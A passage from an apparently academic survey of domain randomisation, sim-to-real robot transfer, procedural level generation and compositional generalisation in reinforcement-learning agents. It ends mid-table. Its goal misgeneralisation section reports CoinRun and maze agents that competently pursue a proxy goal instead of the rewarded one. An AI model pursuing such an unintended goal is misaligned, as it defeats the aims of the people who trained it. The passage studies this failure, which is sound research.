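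Akkaya and colleagues tested several policies on the block task, with ten real trials for each. The table gives breadth as the average natural logarithm of the ranges' widths, so an increase of 0.69 means the ranges are typically twice as wide. The breadth figure for the hand-set ranges is an upper estimate. The simulation column gives results in the hand-set environments.

| Training | Breadth | Mean targets in simulation | Mean targets on the real hand |
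|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 13.8 days | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and at larger scale | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, broadest ranges | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, because only their environments differed. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulated environments like those it had trained in, but much worse on the real hand. The other rows do not isolate the effect of broader ranges, because the policies with broader ranges had also trained for longer. In a separate simulation experiment, policies that started with wide, fixed ranges learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened gradually.

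The Rubik's cube was harder. Existing software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube, which takes as many moves as solving it from that scramble. The best policy, trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 steps over ten trials. It finished the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the hand relied on cameras alone, the average fell to 12.8 steps and it never finished the sequence. A policy trained with manually set randomisation ranges averaged 1.8 steps.

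### Tests for adaptation within an episode

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy adapts to the cube it is handling by running 10,000 simulated trials of repeated flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The policy was also much more likely to drop the cube early on. The timing figures include only trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the average could have improved just from trials in harder environments ending early.

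In some trials the researchers erased the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips and left the physics unchanged. The next flips took longer, and then the times fell again. Part of this delay may have come from having to infer the cube's current motion again, rather than its physical properties, because the policy received no velocities and relied on memory for both. In other trials the researchers kept the memory and abruptly changed the physics. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but failures also rose. Disabling a random finger joint also raised the failure rate, which then fell gradually. The policy never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

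The team also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. After 4.8 simulated seconds, it was right 68 per cent of the time for a policy with narrow training ranges and 83 per cent for one with much wider ranges. In a related test with the Rubik's cube and the block, accuracy for mass was 50 to 60 per cent for one of the two policies, little better than guessing, possibly because the policy stores only properties that affect what it should do. All these tests took place in simulation, so they show that the policy can adapt to simulated physics but do not measure how much adaptation contributed to success on the real hand.

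### Invariance and identification

Randomisation helped the hand's two networks in different ways. The vision network's position estimates had to be invariant to lighting and colour. In the Rubik's cube project, a vision network trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The control policy had to respond to differences in size and friction, so it had to identify the environment implicitly from its own experience.

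When a factor should not affect the action, a researcher can train for invariance directly. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on one version of an environment and added a penalty to the usual training loss L:

L + λ · E‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖².

Here s is an image of a state, φ(s) is an image of the same state with different colours, and f gives the network's internal representation of an image. The average E runs over states and colour changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty makes the two representations similar, so the agent tends to act alike in both cases. Slaoui and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much the policy's return can change with appearance, which is smaller when its action probabilities change less. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is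 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99, so it is often too loose to predict performance.

In one experiment, agents balanced a pole against backgrounds of different colours. The agent trained with the penalty scored consistently well across colours, although it had trained only on a white background. An agent trained with ordinary randomisation over half of all possible colours learned less well, and its scores varied widely between colours. In a car-racing game with random background colours, ordinary randomisation failed to produce a working policy, while the penalty produced one that also worked with new colours.

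This approach requires a way to show the same state with a different value of the factor. It also works only for factors that do not affect the right action, such as the corridor's wall colour, so it cannot be used for friction.

### A theory of transfer to an unknown environment

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, ask how much return a policy trained by domain randomisation can lose in the real world. They model the simulator as a set of M environments, each equally likely in training. They assume that the real environment is one of these and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return. The loss, or sim-to-real gap, is the best possible return in the real environment minus this policy's return there.

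Suppose we can construct a policy that loses at most C in every environment. The policy from domain randomisation has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all M environments total at most MC. Since no loss is negative, the gap in the real environment is also at most MC.

It remains to construct a policy with a small C. If some action in some state clearly distinguishes each pair of environments, the agent can try such actions, rule out candidates and then behave optimally. With H steps in an episode, the gap then grows no faster than (log H)³. When environments may be nearly indistinguishable, the upper bound is proportional to

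D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long has a bound only 10 times as large, so the guaranteed loss per step falls by a factor of 10. A policy without memory can keep making the same mistake at every step, and in the worst case its total loss grows in proportion to H. The two-context example from Biedenkapp shows the same contrast on a small scale.

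The assumption about D rules out irreversible mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider it natural for many robotic tasks and prove that without it the gap can grow in proportion to H. The assumption does not strictly hold for the robot hand, which cannot pick up a dropped block.

For continuous factors, the set of environments is infinite, so the bound instead divides by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If "close" means within a window covering a tenth of each factor's range, that probability is one in ten billion for ten independent factors, and the bound guarantees nothing for an episode of realistic length. Policies can do much better in practice than this worst case, because the right action may depend mainly on a few factors and simple interactions, as in the ten-factor example above. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses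 the same definition of the gap.

The theory explains why memory helps, but it does not cover held-out combinations because it assumes that training included the real environment or environments close to it.

### Objections to randomisation

Randomisation may make a policy too cautious. For example, it might grip every block harder and turn it more slowly in order to cope with very slippery ones. Slaoui and colleagues cite earlier findings that domain randomisation often produces suboptimal policies whose performance varies greatly between environments. A policy with memory can avoid some of this compromise by adjusting to the object after handling it. The hand's speed gives some support to this. On the real robot, the policy with manually set ranges took about 32 seconds per target, while the policy with automatically set ranges took 4.5 seconds after the same training time. The policy with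 the broadest ranges took 5.2 seconds. Wide ranges did not make the hand slow, although these figures do not show how fast a policy made for this particular block and hand could be.

Manually chosen ranges may also stop working when the hardware changes, as the drop from 18.8 to 4.0 targets suggests. Automatic domain randomisation removes much of this tuning, but people still choose the list of factors, the starting values and the performance thresholds. The important factors also differ between tasks. *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) found that randomising geometry mattered more than randomising dynamics. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), distracting objects mattered more than textures for estimating positions.

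A procedure can only widen the ranges of factors that the simulator contains. Andrychowicz and colleagues' policy managed only a few consecutive rotations of a sphere, perhaps because they had not randomised the rolling parameters, or because of details such as screw holes in the hand. Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover unknown effects by adding a network with new random weights in each episode. The network altered the policy's actions and pushed on the object in ways that depended on the state, and the automatic procedure controlled how strongly. This worked better in simulation than training an opponent to disturb the hand. The final policy could still turn and flip the cube on the real robot when the hand was in a rubber glove or had some fingers tied together, though the researchers did not measure success rates in these tests.

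Even with randomisation, a more accurate simulator improved results. On a simplified cube, modelling the finger joints more accurately raised the average from 4.8 to 14.3 face rotations in ten trials on the real hand.

Transfer can also succeed without broad domain randomisation. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation to reach for or push a cube with a three-jointed robotic finger. An encoder, trained beforehand on simulated images, turned each camera image into ten numbers for the policy. They then ran some of the policies on the real finger without further training and reported surprisingly good transfer. They describe this as transfer without domain randomisation, although the cube's colour varied at random among four values during training. The robot hand may still have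 needed broad randomisation, because turning an object among five fingers depends much more delicately on contact and friction.

### Later robots and a test from 2026

Later work on robot hands kept much of the OpenAI approach. *DeXtreme* (2022) also trained a recurrent policy entirely in simulation, with randomised physical properties, to turn a cube, but it moved the simulation onto graphics processors.

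In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used randomisation for testing. They trained twelve policies on demonstrations of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, then changed the appearance of the scenes at three levels. The low level changed textures and lighting, the middle level also changed the camera and the shading of materials, and the high level added distracting objects, lens distortion and different robot colours. Each policy attempted 50 single-skill tasks and 50 tasks that combined two to four skills, with 20 trials per task. All 100 tasks had appeared in training. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those of the two strongest policies, XR-1 and DM0.5.

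| Visual changes in testing | Single skills, average of 12 policies | Combined skills, average of 12 policies | Combined skills, XR-1 | Combined skills, DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 32.8 | 75.1 | 65.7 |
| Low | 57.1 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 60.8 |
| Middle | 53.8 | 23.0 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| High | 47.8 | 16.3 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

At the high level of changes, average success fell by about a quarter on single skills and by about half on combined skills. This is roughly what we would expect if the changes made each step of a task less reliable, because a combined task fails if any of its steps fails. XR-1 was ahead on combined skills when there were no changes or only small ones, but DM0.5 overtook it when the changes were larger.

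New tasks lowered XR-1's success rate more than visual changes did. It succeeded in 80.2 per cent of trials on familiar tasks without visual changes, 55.0 per cent with the largest changes, and 25.2 per cent on new tasks in familiar scenes. Wang and colleagues did not compare training with and without randomisation, so their results show how sensitive these policies are to appearance but not whether randomised training would reduce that sensitivity.

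### Why the real robot is not a test of held-out combinations

Because the simulator drew each factor independently, the hand's training excluded no region of factor combinations. If the real robot's friction, damping, masses and delays all lay within the ranges used in training, the test measured interpolation.

We cannot tell from the real hand's results whether the policy generalised to unseen combinations of factors. Nobody can measure every relevant property of the hand, and the real robot differs from the simulator in ways that none of the randomised factors describes. A failure could come from an unfamiliar combination, a value outside its training range, a physical effect missing from the simulator or a worn tendon. A success could mean that the policy handled a new combination or that the hand's unusual properties did not matter. The ablations do not separate these possibilities,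 because they stopped randomising whole groups of factors rather than withholding particular combinations.

A controlled test could train two policies in the same simulator. The first would train on heavy blocks with normal friction and on blocks of normal weight with low friction, but never on heavy blocks with low friction. The second would train on all three combinations for the same number of episodes. Testing both on heavy, slippery blocks would show how much performance drops when that combination is left out of training, since the physics and the difficulty of the test would be the same for both.

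## Game-playing agents trained on randomised levels

Video games allow a more controlled test than a real robot hand, because a program can generate any number of levels and researchers can keep some of them out of training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun for this purpose. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the character.

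The generator builds each level from a number called a seed, which determines the difficulty setting, the number and size of the level's sections, and the frequency of obstacles. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are about four billion seeds. Training on random seeds is a form of domain randomisation in which one number sets all the factors.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two image networks, averaged over five runs.

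| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. A network that can recognise a level from its image can learn actions that suit only that level, and training on a small set does not penalise this. As the set grows, memorisation becomes harder and rules that work across levels become more useful. The number of levels needed to generalise depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2 per cent of them but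 87.5 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 levels.

### Procgen and the size of the training set

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Seeds control the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games, performance on the training levels also rose once the set passed a certain size. The researchers attribute this to a varied set acting as a curriculum, in which easier levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

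In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen scores are hard to interpret without knowing what random play achieves. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of eight games and compared them with random play on the same unseen levels. Keshari also compared sampling actions from the trained policy's probabilities with always taking the most probable action. The table shows average returns on unseen levels for four of the games.

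| Game | Random play | Action drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

A coin in CoinRun is worth 10, so random play's score means it reached the coin in about a third of these levels. In Miner, the same trained networks scored either five times or half as much as random play, depending on how they chose actions. Always taking the most probable action may trap an agent in a failing routine, as when Ghosh and colleagues' agent kept repeating a wrong guess, but Keshari did not isolate this cause. The agents had trained for only 8 million steps, while Procgen's designers recommend 25 million for easy levels.

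Memorisation is especially clear in Heist. After 25 million steps, agents scored 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the extra training did not raise their score on unseen levels.

### The coin that moved

An agent can generalise well to new seeds and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Procgen's designers found necessary to close the generalisation gap. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random accessible points, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end.

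In every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. The artwork, obstacles and layout varied, but the agent could not learn from this variation which of the two goals mattered. Randomising other factors does not help an agent separate the effects of two factors that always vary together.

Whether the moved coin is a held-out combination depends on how we describe the factors. If the factor is the coin's position relative to the end of the level, "halfway" is a new value. We could instead treat the coin's distance from the start and the level's length as two factors, which both varied in training but always matched. A coin 40 steps away in a level 80 steps long can then be a new combination of two familiar values, like a cell off the diagonal of the texture-and-shape grid.

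Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 in a set of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would, so they had not ignored it completely.

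A further test checked whether the agents had learned to move right or to move to the final wall. The researchers let the character pass through the wall, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference to these estimates. The policy and the network used to train it had therefore learned different shortcuts instead of the goal of reaching the coin.

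In one maze game, a mouse had to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse still went there after the cheese was moved. Varying the cheese's position around that corner helped only a little until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape defined the target, so the preference for colour came from the network's inductive biases.

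### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts sensibly. Their slides illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose images have altered contrast.

Both failures can produce the same low return, so a test has to record behaviour as well as reward to tell them apart. In CoinRun, the researchers counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and separately how often it reached the end without the coin. They also proposed a general test that calculates the probability that a path came from an agent heading towards some goal rather than from a simple device that reacts to what is in front of it. On artificial paths through a grid, this probability was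 above 0.999 for a path leading to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and it requires assumptions about which goals are likely.

Whether an agent fails because it lacks capability or because it pursues the wrong goal affects which remedies can work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment and an estimate of reward. A more accurate model of the environment should reduce capability failures, but it can also make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal if the reward estimate is systematically wrong.

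### How many levels must separate the goals?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how common training levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one need to be. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the wrong policy, though it won't necessarily do so.

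An alternative is to train on the levels where the policy's regret, or optimality gap, is greatest. If a policy can observe the level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose greatest regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, including the rare levels that separate the goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. In two of them, agents trained by domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

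The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly, and some also edited stored levels to make new ones. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all these methods learned the right goal even if separating levels made up only 1 per cent of the training levels. The strongest method used exact calculations of the best possible return and worked in all three tasks even at 0.001 per cent. Such calculations are rarely available outside small mazes. When the editing method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results, it did worse than domain randomisation in a task with keys and chests. With no separating levels, methods succeeded only if they had an editor that could create them. The methods also depend on the reward being correct in these unusual levels.

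### What seeds cannot test

Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks whose levels depend only on a seed, because researchers can choose how many seeds to use for training but cannot specify a long level with few obstacles or withhold that combination. They would have to label the generated levels or work directly with the generator's code to measure generalisation along a particular factor. Seed-based tests can also miss failures. CoinRun's standard generator always puts the coin at the end, so an agent that simply runs right passes the test on new seeds. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game to expose the problem.

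However, Kirk and colleagues argue that training on the full range of seeds and testing on held-out ones should be standard practice throughout reinforcement learning. This matches more real uses than the older approach of testing an agent in its training environment. If an agent will meet conditions drawn in much the same way as its training levels, its average score on new random levels is the relevant measure. The average is less useful when failure on a rare combination has serious consequences, or when a correlation present in training does not hold in use. For future benchmarks, Kirk and colleagues recommend generating the details randomly and controlling the main factors directly.

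*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) lets researchers control more than 200 settings across Procgen's 16 games, such as the character's speed and the number of sections in a level. The games take only about 10 per cent longer to run than in the original Procgen. Researchers can use these settings to test agents on specific combinations, but the paper does not define a standard set of combinations, so results from different studies may be hard to compare.

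The number of levels is also a poor measure of how much they differ in what they require of an agent. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) notes that researchers mostly measure diversity by surface features such as task descriptions, which may not reflect the abilities an agent learns. The original CoinRun levels, for example, looked different but all rewarded running right. The choice of level generator may also matter, but *Beyond Specialization* (2026) reports that nobody had systematically studied its effect on policies for navigating two-dimensional maps.

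### Generating tasks from familiar parts

A generator can learn to assemble tasks from known components instead of drawing levels at random. Working at Google, Gur, Jaques and colleagues did this with websites in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their generator could choose from 40 components, such as text boxes, menus and advertisements, and arrange them over up to ten pages, which allows about 10¹⁴ tasks. The agent received a list of details, such as a destination and a date, and had to enter each in the right field and move through the pages.

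Randomly generated sites were so complex that agents never started to learn. Choosing tasks by regret alone also caused problems. If every agent fails, their returns are equal and the estimated regret is zero, which gives the generator no guidance. If every task is solvable and gives the same reward, the generator can raise regret simply by making tasks longer. An agent with a 50% chance of guessing each step correctly would complete a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts.

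Gur and colleagues therefore gave the generator an additional reward based on task difficulty. The larger the task, the more the generator gained when the best agent succeeded and the more it lost when that agent failed. Tasks grew as the agents improved. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea in a proof of concept, using detailed feedback on an agent's performance to modify its environment.

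The agents succeeded on 92 to 98 per cent of attempts at five kinds of unseen test site, including login, payment and flight-booking forms. The best competing method reached no more than 23 per cent on any kind. On grid tasks that combined steps such as fetching a key and unlocking a door, the new method solved 45 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a method based on regret alone. The test websites used the same components as the training websites, so the website results are evidence that the agents can handle new combinations of familiar components. But the researchers did not withhold particular pairs of components, and the generator could have produced many similar sites during training.

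Gur and colleagues also trained agents on 3,500 components taken from real websites and tested them on held-out real sites. Success rates were lower than in the earlier experiment, ranging from 9 per cent on the hardest payment tasks to 63 per cent on one level of login tasks. The rate for flight booking fell from 95 per cent to between 23 and 31 per cent. The researchers attribute this drop to the uneven mix of components, most of which were fields for usernames, passwords and addresses.

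## Agents that follow instructions in simulated rooms

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) withheld specific verb-object pairs from training, which Gur and colleagues did not do. They trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, then instructed it to lift the rest.

At each step, one component of the agent's network processed the image of the agent's surroundings and another turned the instruction into a list of numbers. The network joined the two results and passed them to a memory, which produced a probability for each action. The network had no special parts for verbs, objects or their combination. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for carrying out the instruction. This is plain task conditioning, with a short sentence as the task descriptor.

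### Lifting and putting

The agent saw a simulated three-dimensional room in first person and had 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects. The room contained two objects in random positions. To find a helicopter, the agent had to come within two metres of it and keep looking at it for five steps without lifting it. To lift it, the agent had to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. Choosing the wrong object ended the episode without a reward.

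In training, the agent practised finding 43 kinds of object but lifting only 31 of them. When instructed to lift the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. In a variant, it lifted all the objects in training, but the lifting instructions gave only colours, as in "lift a green object". It could then lift objects by name, although it had learned their names only from instructions to find them.

In a harder task, the agent had to put a small object on a bed or a tray. It practised this with about 20 objects and practised only lifting with ten others. It then placed those ten with over 90 per cent accuracy. Hill and colleagues caution that control in their room was far simpler than in the real world, and that lifting hardly depended on an object's shape. The movements the agent had to make for each verb therefore depended little on the object.

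### Negation and the number of words

Instructions containing "not" were much harder. The agent learned to follow instructions such as "find a box" for all objects, and "find a not box", which meant going to the other object in the room, for some of them. The table shows its accuracy on negated instructions for eight held-out objects, by the number of objects in the negated training instructions. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

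| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy on held-out negations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 | 97 | 60 |
| 100 | 91 | 78 |

With six objects, the agent tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for all the other training objects, instead of learning how "not" changes the meaning of any word. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, which can only add up what they learned about familiar parts, may explain why the agent failed at this but succeeded at lifting. Finding and lifting both require approaching the named object, so what the agent learned from one verb helps with the other. "Not" reverses the right choice, but the agent had only been rewarded for approaching the object a held-out word names, and adding up familiar parts does not cancel that tendency.

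### Viewpoint and dimensions

To compare environments, Hill and colleagues built a smaller version of the putting task with ten objects. The agent learned to lift all ten but practised putting only three on the bed. One version used the three-dimensional room. Another used a flat nine-by-nine grid, which the agent saw from above in a fixed view. A third used the same grid but showed only the five-by-five area centred on the agent. The table gives averages over five agents.

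| Environment and view | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view | 99 | 40 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| Three-dimensional room, first-person view | 99 | 63 |

Centring the view accounted for most of the difference between the fixed grid and the room, so the third dimension may have added little. The centred view also hid part of the grid, but it probably did not help by forcing the agent to use its memory better, because the agent scored 64 per cent with a larger centred view that showed the whole room.

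Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They centred each image of a simple arcade game on the player's character, rotated it to match the direction the character faced, and cropped it. Agents trained this way played new levels much better, although these tests involved no new instructions. The agent still used a shortcut in one game, where the key and door were always on the left in training and on the right in testing. It worked out which way was left from the rotated image of its own character, until the researchers replaced the character with a plain square.

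The number of dimensions mattered less when agents had to find an object by colour and shape. They trained on 96 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes. On the other four, such as a red hat, they scored 97 per cent in a three-dimensional room and 91 per cent in the two-dimensional grid, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hill and colleagues used the same kind of task to study the effect of movement. They trained a nearly identical network to answer "left" or "right" from only the first image of each episode. It scored 80 per cent on held-out combinations, while the agent that could walk up to the objects scored 100 per cent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of movement, because the single-image network learned from correct answers instead of rewards and had only distant views of the objects.

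### Richer experience or better coverage?

Hill and colleagues argue that a moving agent sees each object from many distances and angles, which works like adding altered copies of images to a training set. A view centred on the agent also keeps the agent in the same place in every image, so behaviour learned in one part of the room is easier to reuse in another. They think strong generalisation may emerge from a rich environment, without a network designed for it.

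Better coverage is another possible explanation for why some agents succeeded. Differences in the instructions seen in training cannot explain the effect of viewpoint, because all three versions of the putting task used three objects for putting and seven for lifting only. But viewpoint also changes how many spatial arrangements the agent must learn. On the nine-by-nine grid, the agent and the bed can occupy 6,480 different pairs of cells. In a centred view of the whole room, the bed has only 288 possible positions relative to the agent, and if nothing is in the way, that relative position determines which way to go. A better viewpoint may therefore help partly by improving coverage.

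Adding objects also appears to help when the viewpoint stays the same. In the three-dimensional room, accuracy on held-out objects was 63 per cent when the agent had trained on putting three objects and over 90 per cent when it had trained on putting about 20, although the two tasks differed slightly. The extra objects were not needed to determine an additive rule, because the agent had lifted every object, and putting even one of them on the bed would have connected the graph of training pairs. For negation, training with 100 words still never paired "not" with any of the eight test words. The larger vocabulary probably helped by discouraging memorisation, as additional levels did in CoinRun.

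*Only-IF* (2024) separates the effect of instruction variety from that of the amount of data, though in text-only models. In its experiments, which fixed the total at a million training examples, models trained on more than 1,000 different instructions followed unseen ones well, even with very few examples of each.

The number of words an agent needs also depends on its network and when training stops. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) tested negation in two grid worlds. To check whether agents followed instructions or just moved efficiently, they used maps with one rewarded object and one penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should earn much more when the instruction points to the rewarded object than when it points to the penalised one.

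In one grid world, agents learned positive instructions for all objects but negated instructions for only six. A network whose image filters matched the size of the grid's tiles earned 2.01 when the held-out negations pointed to the reward and 0.41 when they pointed to the penalty. A standard image network of the type Hill and colleagues used earned 3.02 and 2.97, so it hardly used the instruction. With 20 training objects, the standard network earned 5.05 and 0.20.

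In the other grid world, the test objects were new and the instructions showed pictures of them. After training on 20 objects until its performance levelled off, the standard network earned less when the negated instruction was right (1.18) than when it was misleading (1.61). León and colleagues then tested an earlier version of the network, chosen by its performance on a separate set of validation objects, which earned 3.09 when the instruction was right and 1.26 when it was misleading. Both versions were trained on the same instructions, so the failure came from overfitting, not a lack of coverage. The remedy requires extra objects for validation, and the tile-matched network relied on knowing the layout of the grid in advance.

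These experiments show that plain task conditioning can recombine familiar factors under some conditions. It worked most clearly when training paired a verb with many objects and the required movements depended little on the object. The results on grids show that a first-person view isn't necessary for this, and such a view wasn't enough to make negation work with six words.

### An objective that ties analogous tasks together

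An earlier experiment shows that task conditioning can generalise poorly when there are few objects. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a three-dimensional Minecraft world to visit, pick up or transform six kinds of object. Training covered 12 of the 18 verb-object pairs, with two verbs for each object. The agent first learned to imitate policies that had each mastered one task, then trained further with reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes on the training pairs but only 34.8 per cent on the six held-out pairs.

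An additive rule for three verbs and six objects has eight free parameters. The 12 training pairs form a connected graph, so they would have determined the held-out pairs if an additive rule applied, but nothing made the network learn such a rule. The test was also strict because the agent had to predict correctly throughout the episode whether it had finished the task, and some failures may have come from these predictions.

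Oh and colleagues added an objective based on analogies. The network represents each task as a list of numbers φ(verb, object). For any two objects X and Y, the difference between visiting X and visiting Y should equal the difference between picking up X and picking up Y. The new objective therefore penalises

‖[φ(visit, X) − φ(visit, Y)] − [φ(pick up, X) − φ(pick up, Y)]‖².

When this is zero,

φ(pick up, Y) = φ(pick up, X) + φ(visit, Y) − φ(visit, X).

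This is the same formula that gave the missing wrist height for the mug and the short arm under an additive rule. Here it applies to the representation of the task, and the rest of the network can still combine that representation with the image in complicated ways. A second term pushes the representations of different tasks apart, and a third separates differences that are not analogous. Without these terms, the network could meet the first condition by giving every task the same representation.

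With the analogy objective, success on the held-out pairs rose from 34.8 to 99.5 per cent, and from 49.6 to 99.6 per cent in a two-dimensional version.

The objective works only if someone knows which tasks are analogous. In another experiment, "interact with" meant picking up some objects and transforming others, and the agent never trained on this verb with two of the six objects. Nothing in its experience showed which action those two required, and it succeeded in 2.2 per cent of episodes. Success rose to 99.7 per cent when the researchers added analogies linking each of the two to other objects in its group. The objective supplied information missing from the agent's experience in this case, rather than the assumption that verbs and objects combine independently, as in the first experiment.

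Hill and colleagues' agent could put new objects in place without such an objective after practising with about 20 objects, whereas Oh and colleagues' agent had only four objects per verb. This difference is consistent with the effect of vocabulary size, but the studies also used different networks, verbs and measures of success.

### Text that describes how the environment works

A task descriptor can also describe the environment's dynamics. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues built a grid world in which coloured floor tiles had special effects. A trap ended the episode without reward, a sticky tile took three actions to leave, and other tiles reversed the controls. The program reassigned effects to colours in each episode and gave the agent a sentence about each colour describing its effect, for example that green tiles were traps.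 Training left out some pairs of colour and effect. For example, the agent encountered green tiles and traps but never green traps.

The right action depends on a tile's effect, and its colour matters only for finding the relevant sentence. The researchers compared three ways of combining text and image. The simplest joined the lists of numbers representing each. The second, FiLM, used the text to scale and shift features of the image. The third used attention to estimate which sentence applied to each cell and attached that sentence's representation to the cell. The table gives success rates in per cent for agents trained by reinforcement learning on two kinds of task.

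| Method | Picking up an object, training | Picking up an object, test | Reaching a red ball, training | Reaching a red ball, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 92.1 | 86.3 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
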